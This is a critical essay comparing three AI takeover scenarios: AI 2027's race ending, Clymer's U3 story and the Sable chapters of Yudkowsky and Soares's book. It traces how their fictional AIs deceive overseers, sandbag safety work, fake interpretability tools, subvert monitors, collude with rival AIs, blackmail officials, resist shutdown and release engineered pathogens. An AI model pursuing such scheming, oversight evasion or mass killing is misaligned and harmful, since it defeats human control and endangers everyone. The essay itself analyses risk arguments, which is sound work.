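# Persuasion first, biological weapons last: how recent AI takeover stories are built, and why

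## What are these stories, and what structure do they share?

An AI takeover scenario is a story, part forecast and part fiction, about how an AI could take control of the world against its developers' wishes. Researchers who worry about advanced AI write these scenarios because their arguments are abstract, and a story with dates and decisions gives critics something definite to dispute. The AI in these stories is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. The takeover is the point at which humans can no longer overrule the AI, whether or not anyone has died by then.

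Three such scenarios appeared in 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a period-by-period forecast with two endings, a "race" ending in which everyone dies and a "slowdown" ending in which people survive. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* is a shorter story about an AI called U3. The third story, about an AI called Sable, is part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

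In each story, the AI gets much of what it needs by winning trust, and people fall ill with a disease it designed. The combination is a little odd, because an AI that can talk its way into the heart of a government would seem to have little need for a plague.

### What the authors claim for them

The three stories are meant to be believed in different ways, which is easy to forget when reading them side by side.

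*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes the strongest claim to be a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record; Thomas Larsen, the founder of a policy organisation; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. They call the scenario their "best guess" and give predictive accuracy as the goal. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they were not steering towards any particular ending. They finished the race ending first, and added the slowdown branch because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

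Even so, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their best guess as one of many possible futures. They say the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because from 2027 on AI systems speed up AI research and progress can no longer be predicted by extending straight trend lines. The takeover and the killing both fall in this later, less trusted period. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

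Clymer, an AI safety researcher who wrote in a personal capacity, claims far less. He says that his story is not a prediction and that he does not expect AI to advance so fast or be so hard to control. He calls it "my worst nightmare", one of the most devastating futures he still finds plausible. Halfway through, he interrupts the story to complain that he is 22, has not seriously studied biology since high school, and is trying to invent a superintelligence's war plan. He thinks humanity has already lost by that point in the plot, and he continues mainly because leaving the victory unexplained would feel like cheating. He warns that his guesses about what follows are "probably wildly off". Those guesses include the biological weapons, so he is least confident in the deadliest part of the story.

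The date of Clymer's story is uncertain. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists Clymer (2025) as published on 24 May 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers post. But the story opens in February 2025 and treats that month as the present, with a new AI model just released. A writer who began a near-future story in late May would be unlikely to start it three months in the past. The story was more likely first published in February, before *AI 2027*, though evidence from the story itself can't settle the date.

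In their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead offer Sable's story as an illustration. It follows one route, picked arbitrarily, among many that they think end in the same place, and they rely on the arguments in the first part of the book to make their case. On the companion website, they say they chose the setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They set the story close to the present because a later date would have forced them to invent more technology, and they don't claim to be certain that anything like it will happen soon. They concede that ten stories or a hundred might persuade better, but they had no room for them.

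This position has a cost that cuts both ways. If the details of Sable's plot are arbitrary, a critic who finds a hole in them has not refuted the book. But then the virus in the plot is not evidence that a real AI would use a virus, either. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the reading list that a careers charity compiled for its video about the book, includes a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu under the title "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". (The same charity notes that its video retells Sable with several changes, so people who know the story only from the video know a somewhat different plot.)

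Another reason not to treat the three stories as separate evidence is that their writers read one another's work and talk to one another. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for conversations that inspired his story, and Larsen did safety research at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. The structure the stories share may therefore reflect a common stock of ideas as much as three independent attempts to think the problem through.

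### The common shape

The basic structure has three steps. First, the AI gains access by manipulating people into deploying it widely, taking its advice and leaving it running. Then it turns that access into physical power, in the form of computers, money, laboratories, factories and robots. Finally, it kills people with a weapon, usually an engineered pathogen, which is a disease-causing organism that has been deliberately altered or designed.

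The summary of AI 2027 covers all of this in two short paragraphs. The AI uses superhuman planning and persuasion to make its own rollout go smoothly. The United States believes the AI is loyal and builds robots for it. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a bioweapon.

The manipulation in the first step can take several forms. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through argument, advice, charm or deception, and superpersuasion is persuasion well beyond that of the best humans. Bribery, blackmail and forged orders can achieve the same ends, but they work differently, and we can learn little about one from evidence about another. For example, an experiment that measures how far a chatbot shifts political opinions has no bearing on whether a laboratory technician would take a bribe. The first step doesn't always require much eloquence, either. *AI 2027* says its AI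 finds broad deployment "not very difficult" to obtain, because the humans wanted it anyway and the race with China supplied a standing excuse.

The second step matters because today's AI systems depend on people. They run on chips that people make, in buildings that people repair, on electricity from power stations that people staff. An AI that killed those people would soon stop running. It would first need physical independence, the ability to run, repair and build its own hardware without human labour. Robots provide that independence in *AI 2027*, which is why the release of the weapon comes after them in the story.

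### Older versions

Parts of this structure are much older than chatbots. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, imagined an AI that thinks very fast but has no hands, so it pays, blackmails or fools one person into running a laboratory errand. In perhaps a week, the AI develops molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom and can copy itself. He argued that an AI with such machinery would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. In this scenario, people die because the AI has other uses for the matter they are made of, and there is no weapon in the ordinary sense.

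The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the killing a separate act in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He credits a mature AI with several "cognitive superpowers", including social manipulation, hacking and technology research, according to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary. In his four-phase takeover scenario, researchers build a first AI, which improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and finally acts openly. The open phase may begin with a strike against humanity, using a weapon the AI put in place in secret, such as self-replicating biotechnology.

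The recent stories keep Bostrom's secrecy and his strike but change what happens in between. In the 2008 story, the AI had to fool only one person, while in *AI 2027* a government and its armed forces must rely on the AI for months. Nanotechnology used to do both the building and the killing, but in *AI 2027* and Clymer's story, industry does the building and pathogens do much of the killing. Readers probably find this easier to believe, since factories and viruses already exist. But it replaces one very large assumption with several smaller ones, each of which could be wrong on its own.

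### Takeover is not extinction

One place the chain can fail is between takeover and extinction (the death of every human being), which discussions of these stories often conflate. An AI could take over without causing extinction and rule a living population indefinitely. Clymer's story ends roughly this way, with the few survivors confined to environments that the AI manages. Conversely, a pandemic could kill most of humanity and leave behind an AI that controls nothing and stops when the power fails.

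The two also call for different evidence. Whether an AI could persuade officials to depend on it is a matter of politics and psychology, while whether a pathogen could reach every person depends on biology, geography and public health. Someone can therefore accept every claim about superpersuasion without accepting any about the pathogen.

It is hard to say when the takeover happens in these stories. In *AI 2027*, the AI captures the American government to the point where a shutdown is "very unlikely". A shutdown is still possible then, so on a strict reading the takeover comes only later, when the AI has what the scenario calls hard power. Clymer's story is similarly ambiguous. He declares humanity beaten in early 2026, before anyone falls ill, yet at about the same time U3 estimates that its developer could still clean out the compromised machines with nearly six months of human work. U3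 is counting on the company's unwillingness to lose those months to its competitors. In both stories, then, people are at first unwilling to stop the AI and only later become unable to. This difference matters to anyone looking for a point at which the plot could have gone another way.

"Takeover" can also mean a seizure of power by humans. The summary of AI 2027 describes the slowdown ending as a "takeover" by a committee of company leaders and government officials, who hold power through an AI that obeys them. This is not an AI takeover under the definition above, because somebody can still overrule the AI.

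A takeover without extinction would still be serious. The draft of Yudkowsky (2006) quotes an earlier definition by Bostrom, under which an existential catastrophe either permanently extinguishes intelligent life that originated on Earth or destroys part of its potential. Keeping humanity alive in enclosures would plausibly meet the second condition. So might human extinction caused by an AI, since the AI could itself count as intelligent life from Earth. The definition gives us reason to take both takeover and extinction seriously, but not to assume that takeover leads to extinction.

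In the same draft Yudkowsky observed that there is "a large gap between almost extinct, and extinct". He was contrasting extinction with an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Being reduced to a few scattered groups does not in itself drive a species to extinction. So if the weapon in a takeover story kills nearly everyone, there is still a further stage to explain, in which the AI finds and kills the survivors.

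### How well the stories fit

The three-step structure is an interpretation of these stories, and only *AI 2027*, in its race ending, follows it in order, from trust to robots to a pathogen to the death of everyone. Clymer's U3 gains control of its developer mainly by breaking into computers, with trust as a cover. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers before it releases any pathogen, and it leaves some people alive. In the Sable story, the virus comes in the middle and makes the survivors depend on AI more than before, so it partly fills the role that persuasion has in the three-step structure.

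## How does AI 2027's race ending get from trust to mass killing?

The race ending of *AI 2027* runs from October 2027 to the middle of 2030, with a short look ahead to 2035. Three AIs take the lead in turn. The first, Agent-4, belongs to OpenBrain, a fictional American company ahead of its rivals. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes the American government's favourite adviser. Agent-5 and a Chinese AI then design Consensus-1, which does the killing. People consent to each handover, but their reasons change, and the AI's skill at persuasion isn't always the main one.

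### The vote

In September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain trained it mostly by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and could check its honesty only in a few narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence. It treats the company's rules as a nuisance and cares about people's wishes about as much as most people care about the wishes of insects.

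Agent-3, an older model that monitors Agent-4, notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been trying to do it badly. It also notices that probes that read Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, although such probes also give false alarms. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about these findings to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

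Agent-4 does little to win this vote. It has deceived the company, and if it had hidden its sabotage less well, the evidence might have settled the matter. But humans make the case for continuing, and their best argument is the race with China. Agent-5, the story's gifted politician, doesn't exist yet, so the decision that determines the ending comes before any superhuman politicking. In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way, a change that requires only two members to switch sides.

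OpenBrain then makes some quick fixes, including a change to the written rules and a little retraining, which remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem.

### Managing the overseers

Agent-4's next job is to build its successor. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 designs it to make the world safe for Agent-4 instead. It can do most of this openly, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks much like research on making it loyal to the company. When people ask for explanations, Agent-4 pretends that the work is too complicated for them, though some of it really is.

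OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Its 400,000 copies share a memory and learn from the company's emails and chat messages, and *AI 2027* describes it as better at office politics than any group of humans. It ensures that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop, and it quickly supplies whatever would make the committee trust it more. In an example from a footnote, Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool, which is supposed to show what goes on inside an AI model. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

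Agent-5 persuades by deception, with little need for eloquence. It succeeds because it is a far better engineer than the people checking its work, who can still read all of the code at this stage but can't understand it. The monitoring is also weak because most of it falls to Agent-2, which can't keep up. Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor.

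AI 2027 doesn't treat winning over the committee as hard. Its members had already decided that things were probably fine. Nothing bad had happened since, and China was close behind. (AI 2027 says the committee decided this "months ago", but by its own dates the vote was only about a month earlier.) OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom to design products, run power plants, lobby the government and help with military research.

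At about the same time, China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. The General Secretary fears that America could use its AI to bring down his government, and his own safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he agrees. In October, fear of losing the race had led to the same decision. AI 2027 describes no trick by Agent-5 in the conversation with the President.

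### Agent-5 in government

By December 2027, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly. It appears on video calls as a charming avatar and does the work of an excellent employee at a hundred times the speed. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours a day. AI 2027 compares losing it to losing a laptop and a best friend at once.

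Some officials refuse to use Agent-5. According to a footnote, colleagues call them luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who do use it then outperform them. So Agent-5 doesn't need to persuade everyone, because competition between ambitious people sidelines many of the holdouts, much as competition between countries defeated the proposed treaty. The persuasion it still has to do is fairly modest. It plays down arguments against its own interests when it gives advice, and it arranges small exchanges of favours between politicians.

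AI 2027 says that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup at this point. So much is changing that it could push some crisis to breaking point and use that as a pretext. It decides not to, because people could probably still "pull the plug". According to a footnote, Agent-5 wants to spread into space eventually, and starting a few years later would lose it only a tiny part of what it could ever reach. A failed coup could stop it for good, because humans still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons. So it works within the existing political system and mostly follows the rules. It does something nefarious only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it, and the example given is that it might blackmail a particularly stubborn official.

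This reasoning is sound only if waiting is safe. While an AI waits, it could be discovered, or a rival AI could catch up. AI 2027 removes the first risk by having Agent-5 subvert the monitoring, and the second by having it make a deal with its rival. Without both developments, an early coup would look more attractive.

### How persuasive does Agent-5 have to be?

AI 2027 includes a note on superpersuasion that responds to the objection that no AI could talk a whole government into this. The authors say they are "intentionally not claiming" that a superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything. They don't rule out that an AI could type a few lines that make someone betray their country, but they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, so they leave it out of the story.

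Agent-5 instead uses ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, where it has several advantages. Its advice is better and faster than anyone else's. Many important people already believed it was trustworthy, so it only needs to reinforce that view. Officials are also distracted by other worries, such as voters, jobs, the opposition party and China. The authors even claim that the plot would make sense as written if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist.

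That claim is probably right about charm, but it applies to only some of Agent-5's abilities. Much of the trust in the story comes from abilities that no typical lobbyist has: forging a scientific instrument, learning from everyone's email, and doing each official's job better than the official's own staff. A reader can therefore doubt superpersuasion and still accept the plot. Doubting that an AI could be so useful, or so good at faking evidence about itself, is a stronger reason to reject it.

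The note has its own footnote about the AI Box experiment, a game in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out of confinement. The footnote calls it amazing that the person guarding the box ever loses, since all they have to do is not concede. It also mentions a series of games in which the AI player won some and lost some. We can't learn much about governments from a few games between volunteers, and the plot doesn't depend on them.

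In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives his own opinions, which the rest of the team doesn't necessarily share. He recalls that the team debated whether to include superpersuasion and ended up "weakly predicting" that it is possible. He argues that charisma follows a bell curve, and that if the best humans were close to the limit, many people would be crowded just below it. Instead, a few exceptional talents such as Bill Clinton have nobody near them. He compares them to Usain Bolt, who also stands alone among runners and is millions of times slower than the physical speed limit.

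This is a fair reason to doubt that the best human persuaders are as good as persuaders can get, but it doesn't show how much better they could be. The comparison with running is also imperfect, because a persuader, unlike a runner, needs the consent of someone who can walk away. Alexander doesn't rely much on the point. He thinks the scenario is "overdetermined" and would change little if superpersuasion were impossible.

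### A million robots a month

By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far beyond human experts in every field. OpenBrain releases it to the public after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. According to a footnote, this is true. But the safety case doesn't cover what Agent-5 will do on its own initiative, which is the danger that matters in the story.

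Most people have good reasons to like Agent-5. New medicines arrive every week, and it manages the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced. Researchers who predicted disaster are mocked. Their critics point out that the safety cases are convincing and nothing bad has happened. The researchers reply that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, but by then this sounds like an excuse.

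Persuasion matters more in the next step, when the armed forces hand over control. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises a defence within a few months. The commanders dislike taking humans out of the loop, but they do it. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument to their own side. DeepCent's AI has already worked out what Agent-5 is up to, and the two have agreed to support each other's interests against the humans. AI 2027 doesn't say that the AIs planned the arms race together, though the order of events suggests it. Either way, the AIs are now adding to the race pressure that helps them. The two countries are still real rivals, but the AIs that advise them about the threat are working together.

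Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, explained why he expects the United States to make this mistake. In principle, the country could build up its industry and weapons in a way that would be safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs turned out to be misaligned. He thinks it won't, because doing so would slow it down in its competition with China, because it decided in late 2027 that the AIs were aligned and has seen only confirming evidence since, and because the AIs are superhuman at politics and will steer the decision. The third reason is a little at odds with the claim that a typical lobbyist's skill would be enough. Kokotajlo doesn't say whether the first two reasons would be enough without it.

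To speed the build-up, both countries create special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and the government waives most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for the high salaries, and Agent-5 tells them what to build through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most of the new capacity goes into expanding it further. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that this economy would double in about a year if it were cut off from the rest of the world, and that trade with humans makes it double faster.

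The present world economy doubles roughly every twenty years. AI 2027 defends its much faster figure with the example of a car factory, which makes about its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and AI 2027 guesses that the building weighs well under a million. The comparison is suggestive, but a car factory doesn't reproduce itself. It depends on mines, steelworks, chip plants and thousands of suppliers, which the robot economy would also have to reproduce. Early on it doesn't, so its trade with humans matters a great deal.

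Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, is also unsure about this step. He cites Willow Run, the factory that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War, which was producing a bomber every hour three years after the first request. The scenario supposes that a superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year. Alexander is sceptical, but says he has only "vague heuristics" to set against his colleagues' research. He finds it easier to believe that the AI would get what it needs to begin, because investors would be eager to own part of a superintelligence and a government that delayed would see its economy fall behind its rival's. As for the factories, he notes that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. After these arguments about money and competition, he gives a further reason, that an AI better than humans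 at all trainable skills would also be better at politics.

The plot would still work with a slower build-up, but the AI would take longer to become physically independent and would have to keep deceiving people for longer while they could still stop it.

### The deal and the wait

In 2029 America and China both have many new weapons, including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers and missiles that are harder to intercept. After much debate, in which AIs assist both sides, they agree to end the arms race. Under the deal's central term, which the AIs propose, each country will replace its own AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1, designed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch as both countries swap the software on all of their chips.

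The two AIs made a real compromise to avoid fighting each other, but the agreement is a sham for the humans. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both AIs. The monitors can confirm that it has replaced the old models, but they can't independently check its goals, because the superintelligences designed it.

Persuasion is easy here because the deal offers frightened governments the peace they want. But once the deal is done, the race with China no longer explains why people leave the AI in charge. Prosperity explains much of it. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people live on a generous basic income or pretend to do their old jobs. Some of those who are still scared post angry messages online, but most give in and enjoy the entertainment.

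The other reason is that they have no choice. In AI 2027, everyone knows by late 2029 that the AIs would completely overpower humans in a fight. Most people wouldn't resist, because the AI has captured their political institutions so thoroughly.

Consensus-1 could presumably strike now, but it waits, for much the same reason that Agent-5 rejected a coup. It cares most about succeeding reliably, and each month of growth improves its chances. AI 2027 calls the delay unusually long by human standards. People also trust Consensus-1 more with every week that passes without treachery, and to most of them, researchers seem to have solved the alignment problem. But a hostile AI that was waiting to strike would behave the same way during this period as a loyal one, so its behavior can't show them which one they have.

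In AI 2027's race ending, the takeover happens before the 2030 chapter titled "Takeover". AI 2027 describes December 2027 as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always give it and the monitoring no longer works. Even if a takeover requires the AI to have overwhelming force, it is complete by late 2029, about half a year before anyone falls ill.

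### The killing

By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the economic zones and large parts of the ocean. The only room left is where people live. Consensus-1 asks for permission to build there and gets it with little trouble, because trillions of dollars are involved and it has a hold over government and the media. This is the last time in the story that it gains something through trust. For about three months it builds around the human population, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

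Then the AI decides that the remaining humans are too much of an impediment. This is a thin motive for killing people who had just let it take over the prairies, and the scenario covers both the decision and the killing in a few lines of a very long document. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread unnoticed until they have infected almost everybody, and then the AI triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people who had prepared bunkers.

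By the time the AI releases the pathogens, persuasion has already brought it to a point where no army or government stands against it. The pathogens give it no power that it lacked, and their role in the plot is to clear the land of people.

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, doubts that pathogens would kill so cleanly, and Kokotajlo's replies to him support this reading. Kokotajlo suspects real events would be messier, perhaps more like a war, and says the authors were under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He also accepts that good defences might prevent a single decisive strike, but he doesn't think they would save anyone for long. Even if a country such as France protected its power grid and networks, it would still have to defeat Consensus-1's army of robots and drones, built by the world's two largest economies. On his account, the pathogen is a convenient way to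 end the story, and the outcome depends on who controls the robots.

Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival", which complicates the claim that everyone dies. A footnote adds: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The repeated word suggests that the remark isn't entirely serious. It makes sense only if a stored copy of a brain can preserve the person, which many philosophers would dispute. Even if it can, that does little for someone who is never revived, and the story doesn't show anyone being revived. By 2035 the scans are in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants, and the closest things to living humans are bioengineered creatures that resemble us about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They spend their days in something like an office, looking at reports of what the AI is doing and approving all of it.

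## What does the virus do in the Sable story?

Sable releases its virus while it still needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres, whereas Consensus-1 releases its pathogens when it no longer needs people. Because Sable needs most people to stay alive and working, it chooses a slow disease whose only adequate treatment comes from a version of Sable itself.

### An AI that can't yet improve itself

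The Sable story takes up chapters 7 to 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable differs from earlier models in that it has a humanlike long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and thinks better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic tests it overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and sets it hard mathematical problems such as the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. By morning Sable has proved several modest theorems. It leaves the Riemann Hypothesis alone because a proof would attract too much attention.

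Sable evades Galvanic's monitoring, passes its plans to the copies that the company sells to corporate customers, and is soon running on computers that nobody is watching.

Sable then wants to become more intelligent, but it faces the same problem as its makers. More training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand its own mind well enough to redesign it by hand. The story takes years because, until Sable solves this problem, it is a very capable AI that still depends on human labour. In the meantime it tampers with Sable-mini, the smaller model that Galvanic is about to release, so that the public gets a version Sable designed.

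### Small manipulations in large numbers

For the next two months, copies of Sable-mini quietly gather resources. They befriend isolated people, run social media accounts through human proxies and swindle the vulnerable. They take paid work as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video to pass job interviews. Sable influences lobbyists, manipulates social media algorithms and supplies criminal organisations with sophisticated tools. It promotes robotics research, and a human intermediary sets up some advanced robots for it in a remote barn. To get access to biology laboratories, it bribes researchers, funds questionable labs abroad and argues for more AI and robots in laboratory work.

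Some of this is persuasion, such as befriending a lonely person or fooling an interviewer, but some of it, such as bribing a researcher, is not. Little of it seems to require superpersuasion, because human swindlers and lobbyists already do most of these things. Sable's advantage is that it can do them everywhere at once. According to SuperSummary, Sable can keep a file on every person on Earth and decide how to manipulate each of them.

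Sable has much less standing than Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. Agent-5 advises Cabinet officials under its own name, and they value its advice. In the Sable story, the public trusts Sable-mini as a useful product and doesn't know that anything is coordinating the copies. After two months of this, Sable has money, helpers and some access to laboratories, but no authority over anyone who could refuse it something important.

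### The outbreak

After another three months, Sable mainly worries that somebody will build a competing AI. It spoils rival companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chips. But it can't reach some military laboratories, which keep their computers cut off from outside networks.

Agent-5 could wait because it had made a deal with its only serious rival. Sable can't make a deal because its potential rivals don't exist yet, and it may lose its lead if it waits. It wants to weaken human control while keeping the chip plants and power stations running. Killing particular people wouldn't achieve this, so Sable decides it needs a virus that lets it choose whom to save.

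Sable builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine and uses it to design the virus. This version is more intelligent than Sable in that field but is restricted so that it follows orders. The outbreak begins at a virology institute in San Francisco. A researcher is soon arrested, and claims that he was trying to make a virus that would cure several diseases and that his AI suggested it. In the logs, his AI model repeatedly warns him against the plan. Several accidents help the virus spread: a security monitor is distracted, neighbours play the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult, and the researcher believes his symptoms are just stress.

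These details are rather silly, but they matter to the plot because the plan depends on deception as well as on the disease. They make the outbreak look like one man's folly, and the logs even make it seem that an AI tried to stop him. If people thought an AI had made the virus, they would be much less willing to let an AI treat them.

In the story, the infection feels like a mild cold at first. About a month later, the patient develops twelve kinds of cancer. By the time the authorities understand what has happened, the virus has spread around the world. Existing cancer drugs work against only eight of the twelve cancers, and those drugs are in short supply.

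Six months after the outbreak, 10% of the world's population is dead, or about 800 million people at today's population. AI researchers have died in disproportionate numbers because many of them were at a conference in San Francisco during the early spread. A year later, the cancers come back despite treatment. After another year, the story switches to the second person, and your AI doctor tells you that you have cancer.

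### What Sable gains

The virus first gives Sable more computing power. Before the outbreak, Sable had to get about 2,000 GPUs by theft, fraud or blackmail. Afterward, the world devotes all of its GPUs to running Sable-mini, which can propose a personal cure after spending an hour on a patient's genome. Nobody could reasonably object, because with so many people infected, every spare chip can save lives. Within a week, researchers also halve the time Sable-mini needs for each patient by making it more efficient.

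This probably also deals with Sable's rivals, since chips used to design cures can't be training another AI. But it is one of the less convincing parts of the plot, because a military laboratory that had isolated its computers for security might well refuse to hand them over in a crisis, or might set its own AI to work on the cures.

The virus also gives Sable a workforce. So many workers die that employers have nobody else to turn to, and all resistance to automation disappears. Factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead, and they make more as more people die. In *AI 2027*, it takes special economic zones, trillions of dollars and an arms race to reach a similar point.

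The virus also lets Sable choose whom to save. To kill its opponents one at a time, an AI would have to identify and reach each of them, but once nearly everyone is ill, Sable only has to identify the people it needs. SuperSummary interprets the virus as a way of keeping alive the workers who maintain the data centres. Since each patient gets a different cure, it would also be hard to tell whether a cure failed deliberately or through bad luck.

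Because the cancers keep returning, switching off Sable-mini always means letting patients die. If there were only one wave of illness, people could take back their chips once it ended and ask whether they had become too dependent on one company's model.

The virus gets people to hand over power by changing what they need, so it isn't persuasion in the strict sense. It plays much the same role as the race with China in *AI 2027*, which made it seem reckless to refuse Agent-5. In the Sable story, the cancers make it seem monstrous to refuse Sable-mini. In both stories, people would have a good reason for each concession even if nobody were lying to them. The main difference is that Sable creates the emergency itself, whereas America and China were rivals before Agent-5 existed.

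Sable's plan would fail if a second company had an AI that was nearly as good at biology, because patients could get cures from it and governments could check Sable-mini against it. Sable's sabotage of its competitors is therefore as important to the plot as the virus.

### How humanity dies

Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable comes to understand how it works. It can now write a more intelligent version of itself that keeps its memories and goals, and that version can do the same. It quickly becomes a superintelligence. By then, a shrinking human population maintains the infrastructure alongside androids and other machines that Sable runs.

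The superintelligence develops molecular machinery in about a week, and soon has tiny factories that can copy themselves as often as once an hour. This is very close to Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, in which the AI also takes about a week. The book keeps that older ending but adds the pandemic before it.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the superintelligence probably kills the remaining people on purpose, but they say that the side effects of its engineering could also kill them. Its fusion reactors multiply until getting rid of heat is the main limit on growth, so it lets the Earth warm up and boils the oceans as coolant. Anyone who survived this would die when solar collectors covered the farmland or blocked the sunlight. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's companion website, lists the chapter's speculative technologies, which include a natural toxin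 and very small drones that could deliver it, so even a deliberate killing wouldn't require the virus.

The virus kills a great many people, but humanity survives for years afterward. Sable uses it to take over, and extinction comes later by other means. The takeover is hard to date, because for some time after the outbreak people could presumably still shut down Sable-mini if they accepted the deaths that would follow. They gradually lose that option as robots replace more of the dead. Sable takes over before it becomes superintelligent, whereas Agent-5 was already superhuman when officials came to rely on it.

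### Why the authors wrote it this way

In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. They don't claim that an AI would need a virus. They could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9, leaving out the lonely friends, the bribed researchers and the pandemic.

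The authors think reality allows such jumps. Their examples are the news of the atomic bomb in August 1945 and the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022, a year after experts were saying that AI wouldn't master human language any time soon. But they worried that readers would find a story that moved so quickly less plausible. Partly for that reason, they denied Sable an easier route and put the virus in the book instead.

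They made Galvanic fairly careful for a similar reason. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they say that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have attributed Sable's success to the authors' cynicism about AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much worse than Galvanic.

The companion website, If Anyone Builds It, also sketches other ways the story could begin. In one, AI progress stalls for a decade until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, AI gradually spreads through the economy without any breakthrough. People fix problems as they appear, and things are mostly fine until one ordinary day when the AIs could cut humans out if they worked together. That version has no pandemic because people have made themselves dependent on AI without one.

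*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* offers some hope that a later start would help: governments could require DNA synthesis laboratories to check that they aren't making anything known to be dangerous, and the world could greatly improve internet security. But it presents extra time as valuable only if humanity uses it to change course.

According to SuperSummary, a coda to the story says that the only real prediction is the ending: if companies keep developing AI in a competitive race, humanity doesn't stand a chance against a superintelligence. The analogy given is a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves.

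The chess comparison fits chapter 9 better than chapter 8. A chess game begins with equal forces, and even a very strong player can lose after giving up enough pieces at the start. During the pandemic, when humanity loses control, Sable isn't yet a superintelligence. It begins with no factories, army or legal standing, while humans own all the hardware. Sable might still win from there, but the authors' confidence about a superintelligence doesn't automatically extend to an AI in that position.

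### Is the virus necessary?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that several people find it absurd that Sable needs a virus to justify taking charge, since in reality people would probably put it in charge without being pushed. He agrees that people probably would, but he defends the plot by saying that the authors made things harder for the AI, here and elsewhere, to be more convincing.

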